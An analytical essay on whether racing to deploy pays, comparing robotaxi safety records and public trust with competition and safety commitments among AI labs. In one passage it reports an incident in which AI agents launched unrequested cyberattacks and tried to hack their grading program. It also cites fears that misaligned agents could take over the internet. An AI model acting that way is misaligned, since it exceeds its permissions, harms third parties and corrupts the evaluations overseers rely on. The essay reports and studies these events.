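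**A fleet's safety can be judged much sooner from injury crashes than from deaths.** Human drivers had 1.49 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study, so two million miles without one would be good evidence that a fleet has a lower rate. By October 2023, Waymo had three injury crashes where human drivers would have had around 13, according to Understanding AI's *New data shows Waymo crashes a lot less than human drivers*. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about one time in a thousand. Waymo therefore had good evidence about injuries before most of its expansion, even though it had hardly any about deaths.

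### The case for deploying early

If it takes hundreds of millions of miles to prove whether automated cars reduce deaths, people will keep dying in ordinary cars during the wait. Waymo makes this argument, citing research by the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by RAND's Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared releasing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the futures they modelled, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over several decades.

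The argument rests on four assumptions. The cars must be safer than human drivers on the day of release, and they must replace human driving instead of adding a lot of traffic. Being on the road must make them improve faster. The public must also keep accepting them after some of them kill people.

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that automated cars carry 4% of traffic for five years and are 10% safer. They would save 40,000 × 0.04 × 0.10 × 5 = 800 lives. If they later carry 20% of traffic and are 75% safer, they would save 6,000 lives a year. A crash that delayed this later stage by seven weeks would cancel out the 800 lives saved earlier.

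Early release looks much better if the experience brings the later stage forward. Reaching that stage a year sooner would save another 6,000 lives. Early release would then be the better choice even with a one-in-three chance of a crash that set everything back by three years. Most of the benefit comes from faster learning, so the argument is only as strong as the evidence that companies learn things from public driving that they couldn't learn from test tracks, simulation and safety drivers.

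The first assumption is also hard to check. To show that its fleet's death rate is 10% below that of human drivers, a company would need to drive roughly 19 billion miles, about 70 times Waymo's total. To show the same for injury crashes, it would need about 65 million miles at Waymo's benchmark rate. A regulator applying the 10% standard would therefore have to rely on injury data, simulation and engineering judgement.

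Kalra and Groves make a good case against demanding near-perfection. Their argument does not justify safety shortcuts, because a shortcut may leave the car more dangerous than a human driver, and early release then adds deaths from the first day. Waymo's injury record meets their condition that the cars be safer than human drivers, but Cruise's may not have.

### Public trust after the crashes

The reply to RAND is that a bad crash turns people against every automated car. Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise believe that incidents such as Cruise's eroded trust. Both papers make the point in their introductions, and neither team measured public opinion before and after the incidents.

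The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, has surveyed drivers for years.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride in a self-driving car |
|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, a month after the Tempe crash | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| Early 2022 | 55% |
| Early 2023 | 68% |
| Early 2024, three months after Cruise's suspension | 66% |

Fear rose by ten points around the time of Uber's crash in Tempe and was still high the following year. That crash was probably part of the reason, but a driver also died that March in a Tesla using driver assistance, and the survey data aren't enough to separate the effects of the two crashes. By 2022 fear was lower than before either crash, but the later surveys counted unsure people separately, so that comparison is unreliable.

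Cruise's crash in October 2023 had no visible effect on the national figures. Fear had risen by 13 points in the year before the crash and then stayed about level. The share of drivers who said they would trust a self-driving car was 9% in early 2024 and 13% a year later. Liu and colleagues also cite a figure of 13% as a sign of how sceptical people are, which is fair, but people were already sceptical before the crash.

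Local opinion may follow a different pattern. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former safety adviser to NHTSA wrote that San Francisco was optimistic at first but turned negative because of the sheer number of problems, such as stalled cars and robotaxis driving through emergency scenes. These problems predated Cruise's suspension. For people who encounter the cars every day, repeated nuisances may hurt opinion more than one terrible crash, though this is one expert's impression and not a survey finding.

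Experiments on blame help explain why companies fear publicity even when their cars are not at fault. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues described crashes caused by somebody else to about 5,000 people. Participants held the maker of a blameless automated car more liable than a blameless human driver, and found it easier to imagine how the automated car might have avoided the crash. Cruise's managers faced this problem in October 2023, when a human driver hit the pedestrian first.

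People sometimes blame a human driver more than the machine. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, found this for cars in which the two share control. A company that keeps a human responsible for the driving may therefore avoid some of the blame that a robotaxi company would attract. This fits Tesla's experience with driver assistance, although the participants in these experiments were judging short descriptions and had nothing at stake.

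### What the crashes cost rivals

If crashes seriously damaged the whole industry, rivals should have lost permits, customers or time. After the Tempe crash, Toyota and the chipmaker Nvidia paused their own tests on public roads. The effect on the leading company, Waymo, was small. Seven months after the crash, California gave Waymo its first permit for testing without a driver.

Cruise's suspension seems to have done Waymo, its main rival, more good than harm. Two months later, Understanding AI wrote that Waymo had become the undisputed leader. In 2024, regulators approved a larger service area for Waymo, and its driverless mileage more than quadrupled. Waymo might have grown even faster without the bad publicity, but these figures show little sign of a serious setback.

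Share prices add little evidence, because investors could not buy shares in Waymo, Cruise or Zoox separately. Nvidia's shares fell almost 8% on the day it announced its pause in March 2018, but the wider Nasdaq index fell nearly 3% that day, and Nvidia earned most of its money from other products. Within two months its shares were worth more than before the announcement.

One company's accident is most likely to do lasting harm to others through regulation. California's 2026 rules give officials more ways to restrict every company, including those with clean records, although the state might have adopted them even without the Cruise incident. China's reported freeze on new permits after Apollo Go's breakdown in Wuhan is a clearer example. That breakdown held up every competitor even though nobody died, while the fatal crash in Tempe barely delayed Waymo. The harm to careful companies seems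 to depend more on how regulators respond than on how bad the accident was.

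## Whether the lesson carries over to AI labs

In March 2023, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote an internal email about the rush to launch AI chatbots. He argued that when the industry shifts to a new kind of technology, the first company with a product "is the long-term winner just because they got started first", sometimes by only weeks. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. The New York Times quoted the email in an article available from Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

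The robotaxi race gave little support to either half of that argument. Tesla took about 16 months to match Waymo's weekly mileage in Austin, and Uber's repairs kept its cars off public roads for nine months. But AI labs sell a different product under different rules, and some of their leaders think a small lead could one day grow by itself.

### What the labs have said and done

Google had a chatbot called Meena in 2020 and held it back as too risky. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and soon had an estimated 100 million monthly users. In March 2023, two Google reviewers recommended blocking the launch of Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT. Two people told the Times that the reviewers' director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added some risks to the review, and that reviewers weren't supposed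 to decide whether an experiment went ahead. Google released Bard to some users on 21 March.

If the two people are right, this was a safety shortcut, and it is better evidence of one than Schillace's email, which records only one executive's opinion. Google has never accepted that description. It said it launched Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debate.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests models for severe risks and what safeguards they need, includes a version of the competitive argument. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the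 clause.

A reasonable defence of OpenAI's clause is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a second model with the same weakness adds less danger than the first did. The defence is weaker for models that escape their developer's control, because each one is a new hazard regardless of the others. The clause also means that the least careful lab could lead every lab to loosen its rules, although OpenAI would have to say publicly that it was using the clause.

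OpenAI still treated the framework as the foundation of its safety work in May 2026, according to its announcement of a separate governance framework (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the rules, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It has kept using them in the meantime. In September it classed its Astra model as the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattack ability, which triggered stronger safeguards (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

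The evidence that OpenAI cut its testing short is weaker. The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A shorter review is a shortcut only if it finds fewer problems, and OpenAI was automating some of its tests at the time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also explained that its models' limitations had so far given the company confidence that they were safe to release. Quick testing may well have been harmless while that was true, but the same reasoning implies that tests should get longer as the models improve.

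A dispute from the summer of 2026 is no easier to settle. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

None of these companies has admitted taking a safety shortcut. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comes closest in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he concedes that the company has "made many mistakes" in balancing its influence against the risk of speeding up the field, but he doesn't name a safety step that it skipped. Uber's reasons for removing the second person from its cars became public only because federal investigators asked, and nobody has published a comparable investigation of an AI lab.

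### The labs ask for a slower race

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

That summer a group of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thought a more capable group with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. He urged every lab to act as if the incident had been its own, since milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

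Amodei gave a second reason for slowing down. Since about that summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

Within a day, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea of a slowdown for everybody, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Such an endorsement requires little of a lab, so what the labs did on their own is better evidence of what they believe.

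*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, despite the competitive disadvantage. OpenAI has also accepted a continuing overhead from its new monitoring, which Constantin puts at about 20% of computing power. Like Uber's improvements after Tempe, these changes followed an incident.

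Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons, which were to improve security for the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted a higher standard than it had at the time. This concedes a gap but not that Anthropic had taken shortcuts before, since a more capable model may need better protection than the last one.

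One reader of that post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that staff would expose a sham. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who come from outside the company, have roughly the access of an employee, and could check a claim like this one.

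### What six weeks cost

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated how much these measures would slow AI down. Lifland (2026) reports the results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The group also modelled a waiting period, during which a lab may not use a new frontier model for research on the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) separately calculated the delay to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

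| Measure | Lifland: median delay | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | About 2 months; about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

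The delays are small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The two sets of figures are not independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay.

These estimates offer little hope of gaining an extra year or two, but they also weaken the case for haste. If Lifland is right, Anthropic gained 42 days for security and alignment work while delaying dangerous capabilities by two or three days. A lab that skipped such work to protect its research lead would make very little extra progress.

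The commercial cost could be larger, because customers may get the next model six weeks late. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and the same essay proposed laws that would also slow Anthropic's rivals.

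### How long a lead lasts in AI

Schillace's company, Microsoft, is a good test of his prediction. It invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and put a chatbot into its Bing search engine in February 2023, six weeks before Google released Bard. That October, Meyer (2023) judged in *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race* that the gamble seemed to be working well. By May 2026, Fortune's *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* (2026) reported that the early alliance with OpenAI had not kept Microsoft in first place. The company may have made a good return on its stake in OpenAI, but its six-week lead over Google did not make it the long-term winner.

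OpenAI is a better example for the other side. It launched ChatGPT before its rivals had comparable products, and four years later it is still at or near the top, though not alone. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into a single index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174 on that index, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Top scores had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points represents roughly four months of progress. Eight days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

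OpenAI must have been developing its model for some time, since it could not have done four months' work in eight days, and the two labs were probably close all along. The tie shows that a launch date is weak evidence of who is ahead. It also helps explain why labs feel hurried, because in the patent-race models near equals face the strongest pressure.

The broadest evidence comes from the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, which tracks the best performance a customer can buy at each price. Over three years, the number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from two to eight, and a developer typically stayed there for only a few months. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving each year. A lab that reaches a given level of ability first can therefore charge a high price for it only briefly.

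These figures measure capability and price, not market share or revenue. Data on market share are hard to obtain, as the OECD acknowledges. A company can keep its customers after losing its technical lead, because people get used to one chatbot and businesses build their software around one supplier. The OECD expects this lock-in to become a greater risk as companies bundle AI with their existing products. Growing concern about cybersecurity could also make customers slower to switch.

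Some of the companies that supply the labs have lasting leads. In 2023 Nvidia had about 90% of the market for the graphics chips used to train AI, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. High fixed costs and long development times protect these companies. A lab doesn't get that kind of protection by releasing a chatbot a few weeks early, though a lab with a rich parent company can buy more chips, just as Waymo's parent could fund a longer period of development.

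### When a lead could become permanent

A few months' lead would be worth far more if it grew instead of fading. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) uses a model of two competing economies, a leader and a follower, to study when that would happen. The leader has better technology and uses AI more widely, but both gaps tend to close as knowledge spreads and the leader runs out of new uses.

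Two effects work in the opposite direction. Wider use produces experience that improves the technology, with a strength *β*, and better technology leads to wider use, with a strength *ρ*. When there are plenty of chips, the lead grows if *β* × *ρ* is larger than the product of the rates at which the two gaps close. To use invented numbers, if each gap would close at 20% a year, the threshold is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.5, their product is 0.25 and the lead grows, even though AI isn't improving itself.

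A chip shortage weakens this loop but creates another, in which the leader spends its extra income on more hardware. The third route to a permanent lead is AI that speeds up AI research, because the technology gap then widens on its own.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. After 20 years, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's in about half the runs. In 21% of runs, the two economies were converging. In the rest, the lead was growing slowly, and the leader was on average about 30% richer.

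These shares should not be read as probabilities. The technology gap could do anything from closing at 30% a year to widening at 50%, so about 62% of the runs had self-improving AI by assumption. Calculating from the published totals, about 78% of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whether AI progress speeds up further AI research and whether the benefits stay with the leader.

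Longer head starts also made the extreme outcome more common, though they barely changed how often the economies converged. Where investment adjusted quickly, the share of runs with a hundredfold gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 53% with six months and 62% with two years. That increase is fair evidence in favour of haste.

The model assumes that AI systems work reliably and that nobody misuses or loses control of them, so we can't use it to judge whether a safety shortcut is worth taking to get those extra months. The leader in the model is also a whole economy. If several American labs are ahead of China's, the United States can have a compounding lead even if no single lab does. For a lab to get such a lead by hurrying past its domestic rivals, the feedback would have to work inside one company and outpace everything those rivals learn from it.

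### The conditions for haste, in cars and in AI

In the patent-race models, rushing was most likely to help under five conditions. Self-improving AI would change whether most of these conditions hold for labs, so the table has a separate column for it.

| Haste pays if... | Robotaxis | AI labs in late 2026 | AI labs if self-improvement compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is one finish line | No; companies compete city by city | No; labs release new models every few months | Perhaps; the first to automate AI research |
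| The winner takes nearly all | Not so far | No; eight developers on the OECD's frontier | Possibly |
| The lead lasts | Nationally so far, but not in Austin | Usually weeks or months | Yes, if rivals can't copy the gains |
| Followers learn little from the pioneer | Partly true | Mostly false | True if labs keep their best models to themselves |
| Accidents don't cancel the prize | False for Cruise | Largely true so far | False for everybody, in a shared disaster |

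Followers in AI learn more from the leaders than followers in robotaxis do. Waymo's competitors can't access its driving data, but anyone who can use a rival's AI model can study its answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The OECD notes that developers who release their models openly also lower the cost of entry. Both practices make it more attractive to follow a leader.

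The leading labs can limit how much rivals learn from them. A reader of StanislavKrym's post thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder for Chinese companies, and that those companies have begun to fall behind as a result. A lab that uses its strongest model only for its own research gives rivals nothing to copy. Keeping the model private would protect a lead better than launching early, so the fastest lab need not be the first to sell anything.

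Learning about safety is different, because a pioneer may want its rivals to copy what it learns. Other labs can adopt published safety techniques, and they can learn from an incident like OpenAI's without having one themselves. A lab that waits gets some of this knowledge without having to discover it.

### Who can stop an AI lab

Cruise's crash harmed the company so much because one state agency could end its driverless service in a day. American AI labs have no equivalent permit to lose, but the federal government has found other ways to stop them. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which went back on sale on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice. Parekh adds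 that the government restricted OpenAI's models soon afterwards.

An AI lab can therefore still lose income after launching a product. But the interruption lasted less than three weeks, whereas Cruise never resumed driverless passenger rides. The restrictions on OpenAI also suggest that official action can spread from one lab to another, as China's reported permit freeze did among robotaxi companies. Being careful benefits a lab less if the government restricts every lab.

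The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could discover a shortcut before it caused an accident, which investigators did not do at Uber or Cruise. California's DMV can suspend a company, but the accord gives no official the power to suspend one that fails its audit. The June order shows that the federal government may find that power outside the accord.

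Timing also complicates the comparison. California requires permits for tests on public roads, long before a company carries passengers. An order to withdraw an AI model from sale comes much later in development, and it might not stop the lab from using the model internally. OpenAI's agents misbehaved during a test, before any customer was involved. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block training and internal use as well as releases, and Lifland supports that power despite expecting disputes over every decision.

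The Hugging Face incident is the closest AI has come to a test of how the market responds to such incidents. OpenAI paused some work and took on the cost of monitoring, yet by mid-November it had a model level with the best in the world. The incident did little damage, so a small penalty was perhaps appropriate, but it gives other labs no reason to think a similar incident would make them lose their place in the race. Customers may be stricter than regulators, since the OECD thinks worries about safety and security could slow the adoption of AI.

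### The argument that careful labs must stay in front

The most serious argument for speed comes from people who think AI is dangerous. They reason that if somebody is going to build it regardless, a careful lab should build it first.

Amodei holds a version of this view, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He argues that when Anthropic shows a safety practice is workable, competition pushes others to adopt it. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies soon take an interest in it. He says this works best for the leading lab but also works to some extent for others. He explicitly rejects rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. The main evidence for the effect is his own experience, and he has an obvious interest in believing that his company's success is good for the world.

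The reader who thinks that Chinese companies are falling behind also gave an illustration in which AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the careful lab builds it first, and 60% if anybody else does. If the careful lab drops out, the chance is 60%, but if it competes and has a one-in-three chance of winning, the chance is about 67%. Competing is the better choice, provided that it doesn't make the other labs more reckless. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and if that lowered the chance of a good outcome by seven points whichever lab won, the benefit would disappear.

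With the same numbers, suppose that a shortcut raises the careful lab's chance of winning from one in three to one in two. The shortcut makes the world better off only if the lab's own chance of a good outcome stays above about 73%. The lab started 20 points safer than its rivals, and it can give up only about seven of those points. So the argument can justify joining the race, and even spending heavily to win it, but it leaves little room for dropping safety steps.

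Every lab can also make this argument for itself. If three labs each believe they are 20 points safer than the other two, all three feel justified in hurrying, but at least two of them are wrong. The 80% is a guess in any case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

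### When the disaster is shared

Cruise's suspension helped Waymo, the more careful company. A market can reward safety in this way without anybody intending it, and much of the robotaxi evidence against haste depends on this mechanism. It works only if an accident stops the company that had it but leaves a competitor able to serve the customers.

If a disaster hits every lab, there may be no market left for a careful lab to win. Its caution lowers the risk for its rivals as much as for itself, but it alone loses time by being careful. In models of AI races, a rival's recklessness can even lead a firm to accept more danger.

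Some accidents would fall between these extremes. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months of his September essay, a group of misaligned agents could be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Regulators would probably shut down the lab responsible, and its rivals might survive. But a company can lose no more than it owns. If the damage is far larger than that, the lab will bear only a fraction of the cost even if it goes bankrupt, so it will still have an incentive to move too fast.

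Labs will also find it harder to learn from experience. Waymo could build up its injury record over millions of miles because most crashes are minor. A lab that had trained 300 models without a catastrophe could say with 95% confidence only that the risk was no more than 1% per model. Even that assumes the next model is like the previous ones, but labs build new models to be more capable.

The robotaxi record is therefore a fair guide to the kind of haste Schillace recommended, launching a product some weeks early in the hope of a permanent lead. But it is weak evidence of how the market would treat a lab that risked a catastrophe. A lab could profit more from haste than Cruise did, even though the rest of the world would have more to lose.

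A common rule would solve part of this problem, and Amodei and OpenAI both say they want one. An American rule would not bind Chinese labs, which Amodei says are rarely more than six to 12 months behind. He opposes a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so it probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research now to gain time for negotiations, and resume as slowly as possible if they failed.

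Governments, like companies, can overestimate the value of being first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that an all-out race between states that expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage would itself put American security at serious risk. They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, which would leave the country with less to fear from coming second.
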